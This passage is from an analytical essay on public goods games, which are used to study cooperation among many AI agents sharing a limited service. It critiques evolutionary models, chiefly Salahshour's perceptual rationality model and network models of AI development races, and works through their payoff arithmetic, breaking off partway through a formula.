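# Behavioural diversity, public goods and collective safety among AI agents

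## Public goods games and what "diversity" can mean

A public goods game is a simple mathematical model of a group whose members all benefit from something that each would rather leave the others to provide. Economists run such games in laboratories, and biologists use them to study how cooperation evolves. Computer scientists have begun to use them to study how large numbers of AI agents will treat shared resources. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday example of many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that send requests to one online service with limited capacity. Each assistant can send as many requests as suit its user or hold back, but if too many send freely, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants do not know who the others are and have no way to agree on a norm, and they act too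 fast and too often for their users to approve each choice.

Suppose that these assistants do not all make decisions the same way. They run on different companies' models, and some users have asked for the best result regardless of the consequences, while others have asked for restraint. Theorists and experimenters disagree about whether such differences make the service more or less likely to keep working, partly because they use the word "diversity" for several different things.

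Strictly speaking, economists call something a public good only if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves just as much for others. The online service doesn't meet the second condition, because requests use up capacity. It is closer to what Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, call a common good, such as the fish in the ocean. The temptation is much the same in both cases, because anyone who holds back bears the whole loss and gets only a share of the benefit. Some safety work does come close to being a public good in the strict sense. An openly published tool for testing AI systems, or a published finding about how they fail, is as useful to the hundredth laboratory as to the first. Blomquist and colleagues argue that a company that pays for this work cannot capture all the benefit, so each company has a reason to wait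 for another to pay.

### The linear game

In the standard version of the game, g players each decide whether to pay 1 into a pool. The experimenter (or the computer) multiplies the pool by a number r, the enhancement factor, and shares the result equally among all g players, including those who paid nothing. If n players contribute, the payoffs are:

- free-rider: r × n / g
- contributor: r × n / g − 1

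Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) use this form in their review, *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*. Some authors add 1 to free-riders' payoffs instead of subtracting 1 from contributors' payoffs, which raises everyone's payoff by the same amount and leaves the incentives unchanged.

In a group of five with r = 3, each unit contributed becomes 3 units, which are split equally, so every member, including the contributor, gets 0.6. If all five contribute one unit, each gains 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0. If four contribute and one free-rides, the free-rider gains 2.4 and the contributors gain 1.4 each.

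| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | – | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A player who stops contributing gains 0.4 whatever the others do, because it saves the cost of 1 and loses the 0.6 that would have come back, while the group's total payoff falls by 2. A player who cares only about its own payoff will therefore never contribute, and five such players end up with nothing when they could have had 2 each.

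The temptation to free-ride depends on r/g, the share of each contributed unit that returns to the contributor. In a group of five, a contributor gets back 0.9 of each unit when r = 4.5, a net loss of 0.1, but only 0.3 when r = 1.5, a net loss of 0.7. Even at r = 1.5, everyone is better off if all contribute than if none do. Games with a small r/g are strong social dilemmas. Once r exceeds g the dilemma disappears, because a contributor gets back more than it puts in. Enlarging the group without raising r also strengthens the dilemma. With r = 3 and thirty players, for example, a contributor gets back only 0.1 of each unit.

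The incentives are easiest to see in the linear version of the game, though it is only a rough model of the online service, which may run well up to some load and then slow down sharply.

### How payoffs change a population

So far the players have calculated. In an evolutionary model they do not need to. Each agent follows a decision rule, which settles what it does in every situation it may meet, including how it responds to others. Agents with the same rule belong to the same behavioural type, and types that earn more become more common. The usual way to write this down is the replicator dynamics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces to work by Taylor and Jonker in 1978 and Zeeman in 1979. In its simplest form:

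growth of a type's share = its share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

In the example above, with groups formed at random from a very large population, contributors earn on average 0.4 less than free-riders. If half the population contributes, contributors earn 0.2 less than the overall average, and their share shrinks at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The share keeps shrinking until almost no contributors are left. Much of the theory of cooperation is a search for mechanisms that might stop this decline, such as rules that respond to others or networks in which contributors mostly meet contributors.

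For bacteria the growth is literal reproduction. For people or software it is better to think of copying. Salahshour (2025), in *Perceptual Rationality*, points out that the same equation describes a society in which an agent "dies" only in the sense that it drops one strategy and takes up another. A common rule for such payoff-biased imitation has agent i look at one other agent, j, and copy it with probability

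p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where πᵢ and πⱼ are the two payoffs and β measures how much payoffs count. When both earn the same, p is one half. With β = 1, a contributor on 1.4 who looks at a free-rider on 2.4 switches with a probability of 73%, while a free-rider who looks at that contributor switches with a probability of 27%. At very large β nearly everyone copies whoever earned more, and at β = 0 payoffs make no difference.

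Willis and colleagues apply this rule to users. Someone who hears that another person's assistant gets better results may switch to the same AI model and give it similar instructions. This can make the population of assistants more selfish, even though the assistants themselves learn nothing.

### What researchers have called diversity

In his review of earlier work, Salahshour groups models in which players differ in their network links, activity levels, technology, contribution sizes or strategies. He compares these models with field evidence about ethnic diversity in human communities. These kinds of diversity are unlikely to all affect cooperation in the same direction.

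Differences in decision rules matter most for the assistants. Experimenters find them by asking people how much they would contribute at each level of contribution by others, a method that *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) describes in its introduction. Some people never contribute and a few always do. Many are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more. Others give most when the rest of the group gives a moderate amount. An assistant is also a conditional cooperator if it holds back only while most other assistants seem to be doing so.

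Players who follow the same rule can still differ in what they have or whom they meet. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) reports that in some models, unequal endowments or very uneven networks raise cooperation over a wide range of conditions, but that this does not hold in general. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) ran an unusually controlled test of such differences. Their main experiment gave pairs of people 48 units each round, split either 24 and 24 or 36 and 12. In some pairs, the players also differed in productivity, meaning how much each unit they contributed added to the common pot. The average productivity of the two players was the same in all the linear games.

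In the linear game, pairs earned the largest surplus when the richer player was also the more productive one. These pairs contributed about 70% of what they had, roughly as much as fully equal pairs. When the richer player was the less productive one, contributions fell to about 55%. In a second game, which paid a fixed reward only if contributions reached a threshold, unequal endowments lowered total payoffs regardless of which player was more productive. Some of the gain in the linear game arises because a pair can produce more when the more productive player holds most of the money, even if neither player becomes more generous. The drop to 55% is harder to explain this way, and the reversal in the threshold game shows that the effect of inequality depends on how contributions turn into rewards.

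A third meaning of "diversity" is the range of things an agent could do or become. In *Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity*, Stewart, Parsons and Plotkin (2016) use "behavioural diversity" to mean that each individual has more choices, so it can vary how much it contributes instead of choosing between all and nothing. A population of identical players could be diverse in this sense. Salahshour similarly compares agents whose traits can take any value in a range with agents whose traits can only be 0 or 1, and his claim that diversity often lowers contributions rests largely on such comparisons. A wider range allows more types to appear, but how much the agents in the population then differ from one another has to be measured separately.

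### Composition, spread and mixing

Even among studies of decision rules alone, "more diverse" can refer to several changes at once. The simplest is a change in composition, the average disposition of the population. Replacing two of the five contributors with free-riders makes the group more diverse and lowers its total from 10 to 6. Replacing the other three as well makes the group uniform again and lowers its total to 0. In the linear game, each missing contribution lowers the total by 2 no matter who the other members are, so the losses come from the missing contributions rather than from diversity.

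Spread is how far agents' dispositions differ around a given average. When agents respond to one another, a change in spread can change the outcome even if the average stays the same. Suppose each of five agents contributes if at least two of the others did so in the last round. If everybody contributes at the start, everybody continues, and if nobody does, nobody ever will. Now suppose three of the agents have a threshold of zero, so they always contribute, and two have a threshold of five, so they never do, because there are only four other agents. The average threshold is still two, but this group settles at three contributors however it starts. Compared with the uniform group, the extra spread raises contributions if nobody contributes at the start and lowers them if everybody does.

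People also respond to the spread of others' contributions. Van den Berg, Molleman and colleagues (2015), in *Human cooperation in groups*, asked 240 participants how many of 20 points they would contribute in hypothetical groups of four. In one scenario the three other members gave 10 each, and in another they gave 0, 10 and 20, so the average was 10 both times. Over three such pairs of scenarios, people on average gave less when the others' contributions were more uneven. About 40% of those in the analysis gave less, but a quarter gave more, and those who gave more also tended to be more cooperative in actual play. This is a very clean test of spread because the average is held fixed, but it measures only individual responses to hypothetical contributions, so it doesn't show where a whole group of such people would end up after many rounds.

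Mixing is the extent to which different types share a group. Suppose five agents who always contribute and five who never do are split into two groups of five, with r = 3. If the groups are sorted by type, each contributor earns 2 and each free-rider earns 0. If one group has three contributors and the other has two, contributors earn 0.56 on average and free-riders earn 1.44. The ten agents earn 10 in total either way, but a different type does better. If agents can see the payoffs in both groups, imitation will tend to spread contributing when the types are apart and free-riding when they are together.

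Group size affects mixing too, because large random groups are more likely to contain several types. If half of a big population contributes, a random group of four consists entirely of contributors one time in sixteen, while a random group of 64 practically never does. These all-contributor groups do not offset the disadvantage of always contributing in the linear game, since the average disadvantage of 0.4 already includes them. They may help agents with conditional rules more, because those agents can keep cooperating with each other and stop cooperating elsewhere.

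A fair test of any one of these has to hold the other two fixed. Suppose a researcher has two AI models, one that always contributes and one that never does, and puts them in groups of four with r = 3. A group made up only of the contributing model earns 8, a group of the other model earns 0, and a half-and-half group earns 4. Mixing has had no effect here, because two mixed groups contain the same agents as one group of each kind and earn the same total. Comparing the mixed group only with the best group would wrongly suggest that mixing did harm. If each mixed group had earned 2 instead, mixing would have lowered the total, perhaps because the contributing model was really a conditional cooperator and stopped contributing once it met free-riders.

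## The 2025 model in which diversity lowers cooperation

The claim that diversity often lowers contributions comes from Mohammad Salahshour's *Perceptual Rationality*, published in *Royal Society Open Science* in October 2025. Salahshour studies collective behaviour at the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior in Konstanz. He mainly wanted to know whether agents that reason correctly from distorted beliefs could evolve to cooperate, and whether lasting differences between them would also evolve. In his model, both happen. He bases the claim about harm on a comparison between the main version of the model and simpler versions.

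### How the agents decide

Most evolutionary models of public goods games give each agent a fixed rule, such as "always contribute", and let payoffs determine which rules spread. In Salahshour's model, all agents reason the same way. Each takes the action it believes will maximise its own payoff, but its beliefs about the payoffs may be wrong. In a group of five with r = 3, an agent that contributes gives up 1 and gets back 0.6. An agent that believes it gives up 0.3 and gets back 0.7 will contribute. Offspring inherit these beliefs, so beliefs that lead to high real payoffs become more common, whether or not they are true.

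In the simplest version, each agent has a perceived cost and a perceived benefit, both between 0 and 1, and contributes when the perceived benefit is larger. Contributing still dies out as long as r is below g, as it does in a population of plain contributors and free-riders, but the agents' beliefs stay very varied. An agent that puts the cost at 0.9 and the benefit at 0.1 free-rides, and so does one that puts them at 0.5 and 0.4. The two earn the same, so neither displaces the other.

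Cooperation appears once agents can take account of each other's beliefs. Each agent now has a third trait, s, between 0 and 1, which is the weight it gives to its groupmates' beliefs as against its own. Let A be the agent's own perceived net benefit (perceived benefit minus perceived cost), and let B be the average of the same quantity among its groupmates. The agent contributes if

(1 − s) × A + s × B > 0

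An agent with A = 0.4 and s = 0.5 free-rides if its groupmates are pessimistic, with B = −0.6, because the sum is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If B = 0.1, the sum is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 and the agent contributes. It switches at B = −0.4, where the sum is zero. An agent with s = 0 ignores its groupmates and either always contributes or never does, depending on the sign of A. An agent with s = 1 considers only its groupmates' beliefs.

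Agents with s above 0 are unusual conditional cooperators because they respond to their groupmates' beliefs rather than their past actions. There are no earlier rounds, and the model gives every agent accurate knowledge of its groupmates' beliefs without reducing its payoff. An agent's beliefs therefore also affect the others. In a group of five, an agent whose A rises by 0.4 raises B by 0.1 for each of the other four. An agent with both A and s close to 1 makes its groupmates more likely to contribute, but hardly relies on its own optimism when deciding whether to contribute. Salahshour calls this a deceptive strategy.

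### How the population evolves

In the well-mixed version, the program divides the population at random into groups of five in each generation. Every agent plays once, adds its payoff to a base payoff of 1 from other activities, and has offspring in proportion to the total. With four contributors and one free-rider at r = 3, the free-rider's total is 3.4 and each contributor's is 2.4, so the free-rider can expect about 1.4 times as many offspring. Without the base payoff, a lone contributor would have a negative total. Each trait has a 0.001 probability of mutating to a random value in its permitted range.

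In the other version, the agents sit on a square lattice and play with their four nearest neighbours. Each agent takes part in five games, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour, and gets the average payoff. The populations range from 6,400 to 25,600 agents, and most runs last 5,000 to 7,000 generations. The simulations start from the worst conditions for cooperation, with all agents ignoring one another and perceiving no benefit from the public good.

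Even from this start, contributing evolves in both versions. It evolves further on the lattice, where agents also come to give more weight to each other's beliefs. Over a wide range of r, some agents contribute and others don't. Optimists, with A above 0, tend to have a high s, while pessimists tend to have a low one. Salahshour interprets this as the evolution of consistent personalities, but the formula also suggests a less flattering interpretation, because both tendencies favour free-riding. In any given group, a higher s can only switch an optimist from contributing to free-riding, or a pessimist from free-riding to contributing.

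### Eight types, none of them stable

To see what the different agents do for one another, Salahshour reduced each trait to two values, 0 and 1. An agent then has one of four possible perceptions and either ignores its group (s = 0) or follows it (s = 1), which makes eight behavioural types.

| Perception | Cost | Benefit | If the agent ignores its group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 0 | 1 | Always contributes |
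| Anti-harmony | 1 | 0 | Never contributes |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| Public good | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |

Agents that follow the group use the average net benefit perceived by all five members, including themselves, so all the followers in a group reach the same conclusion. Neutral and Public good perceptions have a net benefit of zero, so the average is positive if more members have Harmony than Anti-harmony perceptions, and negative if fewer do. When the net benefit is zero, contributing and free-riding look equally good to an agent. Salahshour then averages the payoffs over all the outcomes consistent with this, so an indifferent agent in effect contributes half the time.

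A type is evolutionarily stable if a population made up of it can resist any other type that appears in small numbers. Salahshour uses two conditions, which he takes from the biologist John Maynard Smith:

- In a population of residents, a resident earns more than a newcomer would.
- If they would earn the same there, a resident earns more than a newcomer in a population of newcomers.

He checks all eight types for r between 1 and g and finds that none is stable. For example, suppose again that r = 3 and groups have five members. In a population of Harmony agents, everybody contributes and earns 2. An Anti-harmony agent that ignores its group would earn 2.4 there, so it would spread.

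Once Anti-harmony agents have taken over, everyone earns 0. A Neutral agent that follows its group also earns 0 among them, because the group's average is negative and it free-rides like the rest, so the first condition gives a tie. In a population of Neutral followers, everyone is indifferent, contributes half the time and earns 1 on average, but an Anti-harmony agent would make its whole group stop contributing and earn 0. The Neutral followers therefore win the tie-break. Their advantage is tiny at first, because they gain only in groups with no Anti-harmony agents. If the population had only these two types and a tenth were Neutral followers, only one in 10,000 of those followers would have four groupmates of its own type.

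A Harmony agent, in turn, does well among Neutral followers. Its optimism raises the average above zero, so all five members contribute and it earns 2, while the typical Neutral follower in other groups earns 1. Each of the three types can therefore be displaced by another, as in rock-paper-scissors.

A mixture of types can be stable even when no single type is, although Salahshour describes the resulting populations as "ever-shifting". His equations for the eight types settle on a fixed mixture in groups of four or five, but can cycle in groups of three. At r = 2.3, for example, reliance on others' beliefs rises and falls, and cooperation rises and falls after it. Salahshour explains that small groups are more often all of one type. This makes payoffs more similar within each type and the average differences between types larger, so different types have the highest average payoff at different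 times.

Raising r does not always raise cooperation either. In groups of three, cooperation can evolve when r is only slightly above 1, because followers of the Neutral and Public good types displace many Anti-harmony agents. Harmony followers then spread too, but Anti-harmony agents exploit them, and cooperation declines until r reaches about 1.5. Cooperation then recovers as Harmony followers do better in groups of their own kind. From about r = 2 to r = 2.7 it stays nearly level, because agents that contribute at random become more common. These agents have a net benefit of zero, so they do not lower the group's average, and Harmony followers keep contributing alongside them. Above 2.7, the net loss from contributing is small enough for all the Harmony agents to gain.

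### What the claim about diversity rests on

Salahshour compares the eight binary types with agents whose traits can take any value between 0 and 1. At small r, where the social dilemma is strong, the binary agents contribute more, both in well-mixed populations and on the lattice. He summarises this as "reduced diversity leads to higher cooperation". He writes that diversity can help at large r, especially on the lattice.

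In a second comparison, Salahshour keeps the traits continuous but lets only one of the two perceptions evolve. One version fixes the perceived cost at its true value of 1 and lets the perceived benefit evolve. The other fixes the perceived benefit at its true value of r/g and lets the perceived cost evolve. The weight s evolves in both. In well-mixed populations, both versions produce more cooperation than the version in which both perceptions evolve, and the agents are more optimistic and rely more on one another's beliefs. Between about r = 3.5 and r = 4.7, cooperation is highest when only the perceived cost evolves.

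He attributes these results to a race between the different types, which simpler dynamics calm down. He doesn't explain how the race works, but the decision rule allows something like it. Consider again the agent with A = 0.4 and s = 0.5, and a mutant with the same A but s = 0.6. In a group with B = −0.3, the first agent contributes (0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05) and the mutant doesn't (0.16 − 0.18 = −0.02). At r = 3 the mutant saves 0.4. Its groupmates respond only to its A, which hasn't changed, so they contribute as much as before. A mutant with a slightly higher s could then save a little more, and so on.

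The binary agents cannot take such small steps. All followers in a group act together, so a Harmony follower can free-ride while the others contribute only by becoming an Anti-harmony agent, which ignores the group. In a group with two Harmony agents, one Anti-harmony agent and two Neutral ones, this switch would shift the majority from Harmony to Anti-harmony, and the followers would stop contributing too. Agents have less incentive to free-ride when doing so stops the contributions they would benefit from.

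If this is how the race works, the harm comes from diversity in what an agent could become, which lets evolution take many small steps. It would occur even if the agents in the population at any one time were all rather alike.

Not all models in which the range of options grows agree with Salahshour's. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2025) extended a game with communication to its full set of eight strategies and found that cooperation on a lattice survived under a wider range of conditions. In Salahshour's earlier model, from *Evolution of cooperation and consistent personalities in public goods games* (2021), consistent differences between cooperative and selfish agents helped cooperation.

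### Other differences between the versions

The versions differ in several ways besides how diverse their agents are, which makes the comparisons less convincing.

| Version | Perceived cost | Perceived benefit | Whose beliefs count in the average | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Groupmates' | 10,000 |
| Binary | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Whole group's | 25,600 mixed, 6,400 lattice |
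| Only benefit evolves | 1 | 0 to 2 | Groupmates' | 6,400 |
| Only cost evolves | 0 to 2 | r/g | Groupmates' | 6,400 |

The difference in population sizes is probably the least serious problem. Salahshour reports that agents in smaller populations evolve to rely more on each other's beliefs, which in this model is associated with more cooperation. In the well-mixed comparison the binary population was larger, so its size should have reduced its cooperation. On the lattice it was smaller, which may have increased its cooperation somewhat.

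In a group of five, an agent that averages over the whole group gives a weight of one fifth to its own belief and four fifths to the others', as a continuous agent with s = 0.8 does under the original rule. The binary version therefore rules out agents with s between 0.8 and 1 as well as those between 0 and 0.8. An optimist with s close to 1 contributes in fewer groups than one with s = 0.8 but encourages the others just as much. Excluding such optimists may protect cooperation, and this effect would be unrelated to the number of types.

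Ties may matter more, because half of the possible perceptions in the binary version have a net benefit of exactly zero, whereas two continuous traits almost never have the same value. Some continuous agents resemble the Neutral followers, since their A is close to zero and they mostly follow the group. But no continuous agent matches the Neutral and Public good agents that ignore their group and contribute half the time. With s = 0, a continuous agent always contributes if its A is even slightly positive and never contributes if its A is even slightly negative.

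Agents that contribute at random pull the population's contributions towards one half, so they raise the total when nearly everyone else free-rides and lower it when nearly everyone else contributes. If enough of them persist, they could explain why Salahshour finds more cooperation in the binary version at small r and less at large r. He also finds that indifferent types are key to why no type is stable. Adding them changes the composition of the population, so a fair comparison has to either remove them from the binary version or add them to the continuous one.

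The second comparison avoids these two problems because its traits are continuous and all its agents average over their groupmates, but it has others. Agents that know the true cost or the true benefit have information that agents in the full version lack, so the comparison changes how accurate beliefs are as well as how many of them can evolve. These agents also have one fewer trait, so only about 0.2% of offspring have a mutation in some trait, compared with 0.3% in the full version.

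Salahshour also had to widen the range of the evolving perception from 0–1 to 0–2. Otherwise no agent that knew the true cost of 1 could have thought the benefit larger, and none would have contributed on its own judgment. This changes the mix of beliefs that mutation supplies. In the full version, half of all random pairs of perceptions favour contributing. The proportion is the same when only the benefit evolves, because half the values between 0 and 2 are above the true cost of 1. When only the cost evolves, at r = 3, only perceived costs below 0.6 favour contributing, and these make up 30% of the range.

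This last figure counts in Salahshour's favour. Random mutation supplies fewer optimists when only the cost evolves, yet more cooperation evolves than in the full version, so the result is hard to attribute to mutation introducing more cooperative agents. The two comparisons give fairly good reason to think that restricting what can evolve tends to raise cooperation in this model when the dilemma is strong. They reach this result in different ways, and it would be a coincidence if unrelated side effects explained both. They are much weaker evidence that a population contributes less because its members differ more.

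### How diverse the populations actually were

Answering that would require a measure of diversity that works in all the versions. For the continuous traits, Salahshour uses the shape of the distribution of beliefs. The tails follow a power law, and a smaller exponent means a longer tail, with more agents holding extreme views. In the well-mixed continuous version, the exponent for agents with a high perceived ratio of benefit to cost is 1.98 at r = 1.5 and about 1.3 to 1.4 at r = 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. We can't use this measure to determine whether the binary populations were more or less diverse, because a power law can't be fitted to a trait with two values.

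The exponents also don't fit the claim well. Beliefs are least diverse at r = 1.5, where the dilemma is strongest. Salahshour finds that an exponent close to 2 goes with uniform behaviour, in which nearly everyone free-rides or nearly everyone contributes. Where nearly all the continuous agents free-ride and some of the binary agents contribute, the binary population's behaviour is more diverse. One could equally describe such a case as a varied population outperforming a uniform one.

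Diversity in beliefs can also be a poor guide to diversity in decisions. If every agent's A became ten times as large, beliefs would be spread ten times as widely, but no agent would decide differently, because the sign of (1 − s) × A + s × B would stay the same. In the simplest version of the model, agents hold a wide range of beliefs but contribute exactly as much as a population of plain contributors and free-riders.

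Under this rule, more spread in A within a single group can raise or lower the number of contributors, even if the average stays the same. Suppose all five members have s = 0.5. If they all have A = −0.1, none of them contributes. If three pessimists have A = −0.5 and two optimists have A = 0.5, the average is still −0.1, but for each optimist B is −0.25 and the sum is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125, so both optimists contribute. The pessimists still don't. If the average is 0.1 instead, five identical members all contribute, but in a group of three optimists and two pessimists only the three optimists do.

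A wider spread of beliefs thus raises contributions in the pessimistic group and lowers them in the optimistic one. One would expect pessimism to evolve in strong dilemmas, and contributions there cannot fall below zero. In such conditions, the immediate effect of diversity in beliefs may well be positive. Any harm probably arises over many generations, because diversity gives free-riders contributors to exploit or allows the small steps described above.

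### A simulation that would isolate diversity

Salahshour remarks that nobody seems to have studied empirically how the effect of diversity depends on the strength of the dilemma. A more controlled test within the model would be an easy first step. Salahshour's *Data and Code for Perceptual Rationality* (2025) contains separate MATLAB functions for the continuous, binary and one-perception versions, which a researcher could merge into one program that uses the same population size, averaging rule and mutation rate for all three.

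One experiment would vary only the number of values that the perceptions can take, such as 2, 3, 5, 11 and 101, evenly spaced between 0 and 1, while s stays continuous. To remove ties, the program could shift every perceived cost slightly down in one set of runs and up by the same amount in another. Agents that would have been indifferent would then all lean towards contributing in the first set and towards free-riding in the second. If cooperation at small r falls steadily in both sets as the number of values grows, Salahshour's race between types becomes a much better explanation. If the difference between the versions disappears or changes direction depending on the shift, ties were responsible for much of it. Similar runs could vary the steps in s, which may matter more, since the undercutting agent in the earlier example changes only its s.

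A second experiment would vary the spread of beliefs without changing which values are available. In each generation, the program would move every agent's A part of the way towards the population's average before the game starts, but pass the original values on to the offspring. This would change neither the average belief during play nor the supply of mutants. The spread shouldn't shrink to zero, because agents with identical beliefs would all act alike and earn the same, so selection would have no differences to act on. The researcher would also have to record the average A over time, since changing the spread may change which beliefs evolve.

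The same program could separate spread from mixing by sorting some of the agents into groups with similar beliefs instead of forming all groups at random. In every experiment, it should also present each agent with a fixed set of imaginary groups and record the ones in which the agent would contribute. The average of these answers measures composition, and the variation between agents measures behavioural diversity, for two values as well as for a continuum.

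Evidence that narrowing the spread raises long-run contributions at small r would support the claim that diversity lowers cooperation. If only the finer steps mattered, a population with a few fixed decision rules would avoid the harm Salahshour describes, however much those rules differed.

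## Models in which diversity raises cooperation

In 2008, Santos, Santos and Pacheco published the best-known model in which diversity raises cooperation. The agents have only two decision rules, always contribute and never contribute, but they differ in how many games they play. Perc and colleagues describe the model in their review.

### Unequal numbers of connections

The agents are on a network, and each one hosts a game and joins those its neighbours host, as on Salahshour's lattice. An agent with k neighbours therefore plays k + 1 games. On a scale-free network, most agents have few neighbours, but a few, called hubs, have very many.

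The model has two versions. In the first, each contributor puts 1 into every game it plays, so a contributing hub gives far more in total than anyone else. In the second, each contributor has a budget of 1 and divides it equally among its games. A later review, *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020), recommends the second version for finite resources. After each round, every agent may copy one neighbour's rule, but only if that neighbour earned more.

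With the fixed budget, contributors can survive on unequal networks once r is about 0.3 times the average group size, or about 1.5 if agents have four neighbours on average. This is less than half of what they need on a lattice. Contributors take over unequal networks completely at values of r that are too low for any of them to survive on regular networks. When they contribute 1 per game instead, unequal networks help them much less.

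A small example shows why the budget matters. Suppose a hub has nine neighbours, each connected only to the hub, r is 1.5, and the hub and three of its neighbours contribute. The hub plays ten games and each neighbour plays two.

| | Budget of 1 | 1 per game |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing hub earns | 1.04 | −0.40 |
| Each free-riding neighbour earns | 0.32 | 1.35 |

With the fixed budget, the contributing hub earns more than the free-riders around it, and some of them copy it. Each one that switches adds 0.45 to the hub's payoff, which reaches 3.74 once all nine contribute. If contributors instead give 1 to each game, the hub earns less than the free-riders and is likely to copy one of them.

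With a fixed budget and three contributing neighbours, a free-riding hub earns even more at first, 1.35. But its neighbours copy it too, and once they have all stopped contributing, it earns nothing. Being copied raises a contributing hub's payoff and lowers a free-riding hub's, so if the two are linked, the free-rider will probably end up copying the contributor. The dilemma remains, since the contributing hub would still gain 0.31 by stopping its contributions if nobody reacted.

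The hub has an advantage only if its many games are worth playing. If every agent also paid a fee of 0.1 per game, the contributing hub in the example would earn 0.04 and its free-riding neighbours 0.12, so nobody would want to copy the hub. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* makes this argument for two-player games. According to Perc and colleagues, cooperation falls if the best-connected contributors pay the most and rises if the least-connected ones do. Cooperation also falls if hubs are linked mainly to other hubs.

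Unequal connections may not be what raises cooperation in the 2008 model, because the network also determines the groups. Hubs host large games, other agents host small ones, and the same agents meet repeatedly in overlapping groups. Perc and colleagues describe later work that separated the two factors by comparing a scale-free distribution of connections with a much more even one while keeping the groups the same. The groups mattered more than the distribution of connections. Peña and Rochat then found that overlap between groups was a key factor. Overlap lets contributors benefit each other in several games at once, so some of the apparent benefit of diversity may come from reduced mixing.

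### Safe and unsafe AI developers on a network

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea of unequal networks to companies that develop AI. Each developer either always takes safety precautions or never does, and it races against each of its neighbours separately. Precautions cost money and take time. An unsafe developer is s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p a disaster wipes out everything it has gained.

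If the final prize can be won soon, it is much larger than the income along the way, which can be left out of the comparison. Let s = 1.5, p = 0.5 and the prize be worth 100 per round to a safe developer that wins it alone. Two safe developers share the prize and get 50 each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize sooner, for an expected payoff of 75, and the safe one gets nothing. Two unsafe developers get an expected 37.5 each. Both would be better off if both were safe, but each does better by being unsafe whatever the other does.

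When every developer races every other, Cimpeanu and colleagues expect unsafe development to spread if p lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s) (33% and 78% for s = 1.5), even though safe development would be collectively better. Arranging the developers on a lattice with four or eight neighbours each hardly changes the outcome. On scale-free networks, unsafe development is less common for almost all parameter values, and even less common if a developer's rivals also tend to be one another's rivals. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that inequality among developers reduces the need for regulation, and that regulators might influence the whole field through a few well-connected participants.

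I don't put much weight on the first conclusion, because disasters in the model harm only the developers that took the risk, which makes safety a private precaution rather than a public good. The model also counts only the developers' payoffs, and by that standard a reduction in unsafe development isn't always an improvement. When the risk is low enough, the developers are collectively better off if they all skip the precautions.

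### Unequal shares of the proceeds

In *Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?*, Perc (2011) gives all agents the same number of neighbours but unequal shares of what their groups produce. Each agent has a permanent multiplier on its share, and the multipliers average 1 across the population. They are spread evenly over a range in the moderate version, while in the strong version they follow an exponential distribution, which gives a few agents far more than the rest.

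On a square lattice, with groups of five, contributors need r to be at least 3.74 if the shares are nearly equal, but 2.45 is enough if the multipliers are spread evenly between 0 and 2. At r = 2.45, every agent still loses by contributing, though those with the highest multipliers lose very little. An agent with a multiplier of 2 gets back 2 × 2.45/5 = 0.98 of each unit it contributes.

The strong version lowers the minimum r about as much, but fewer agents contribute once r is above it. Fewer conditions lead everyone to contribute, and on a random network none do. This surprised Perc, because earlier work on two-player games had found that strong inequality helped most. He did not match the two distributions on a common measure such as the standard deviation, so the difference may come from their shape as much as from the amount of inequality.

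Flores, Vainstein and colleagues found in *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2023) that unequal contributions among agents can reduce cooperation, contrary to many earlier results on heterogeneity.

### More levels of contribution

Stewart and colleagues define diversity as a wider choice of contributions, and they tested whether it helps players cooperate. Two players play an endlessly repeated game, and each decides how much to contribute based on what both contributed in the previous round. Players in one population can contribute only 0 or 1, while those in another can choose among eleven levels from 0 to 1.

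A player can protect cooperation by investing a high amount, C₂, as long as its partner cooperates, and dropping to a lower amount, C₁, when the partner doesn't. In a population of N players, Stewart and colleagues show that some strategy of this kind can resist every possible newcomer if, and only if,

C₁/C₂ < (r − 1) / (r/2 + 1/(N − 2))

For r = 1.5 and N = 100, the right-hand side is 0.66, so a drop from 1 to 0.6 is a large enough threat. Players with two levels have only one pair, 0 and 1. With eleven levels there are 55 pairs, and 40 meet the condition, but only seven of those include the top level. With the other 33, a population can settle below the top level, for example at half of what it could invest, and no newcomer that invests more will do better.

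Their simulations fit this. When returns are low, few strategies sustain cooperation, and the population with eleven levels earns more because more of these strategies are available to it. When returns are high, the eleven-level population earns roughly 10% less than the population with two levels because it often gets stuck below the maximum. *Diversity of game strategies promotes the evolution of cooperation* (2010) also reports a benefit from allowing strategies beyond plain contributing and free-riding.

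Players in Stewart and colleagues' simulations rarely differed from one another, whatever the size of their repertoire. New strategies appeared so infrequently that each one died out or took over the population before the next appeared.

### Preferences that split into types

Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, let differences between agents evolve from a uniform start. Their players are rational and know the true payoffs, but differ in how much they care about one another. Random groups of n players jointly produce a good, and each player i chooses an effort eᵢ. The amount produced is

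G = (average of eᵢ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

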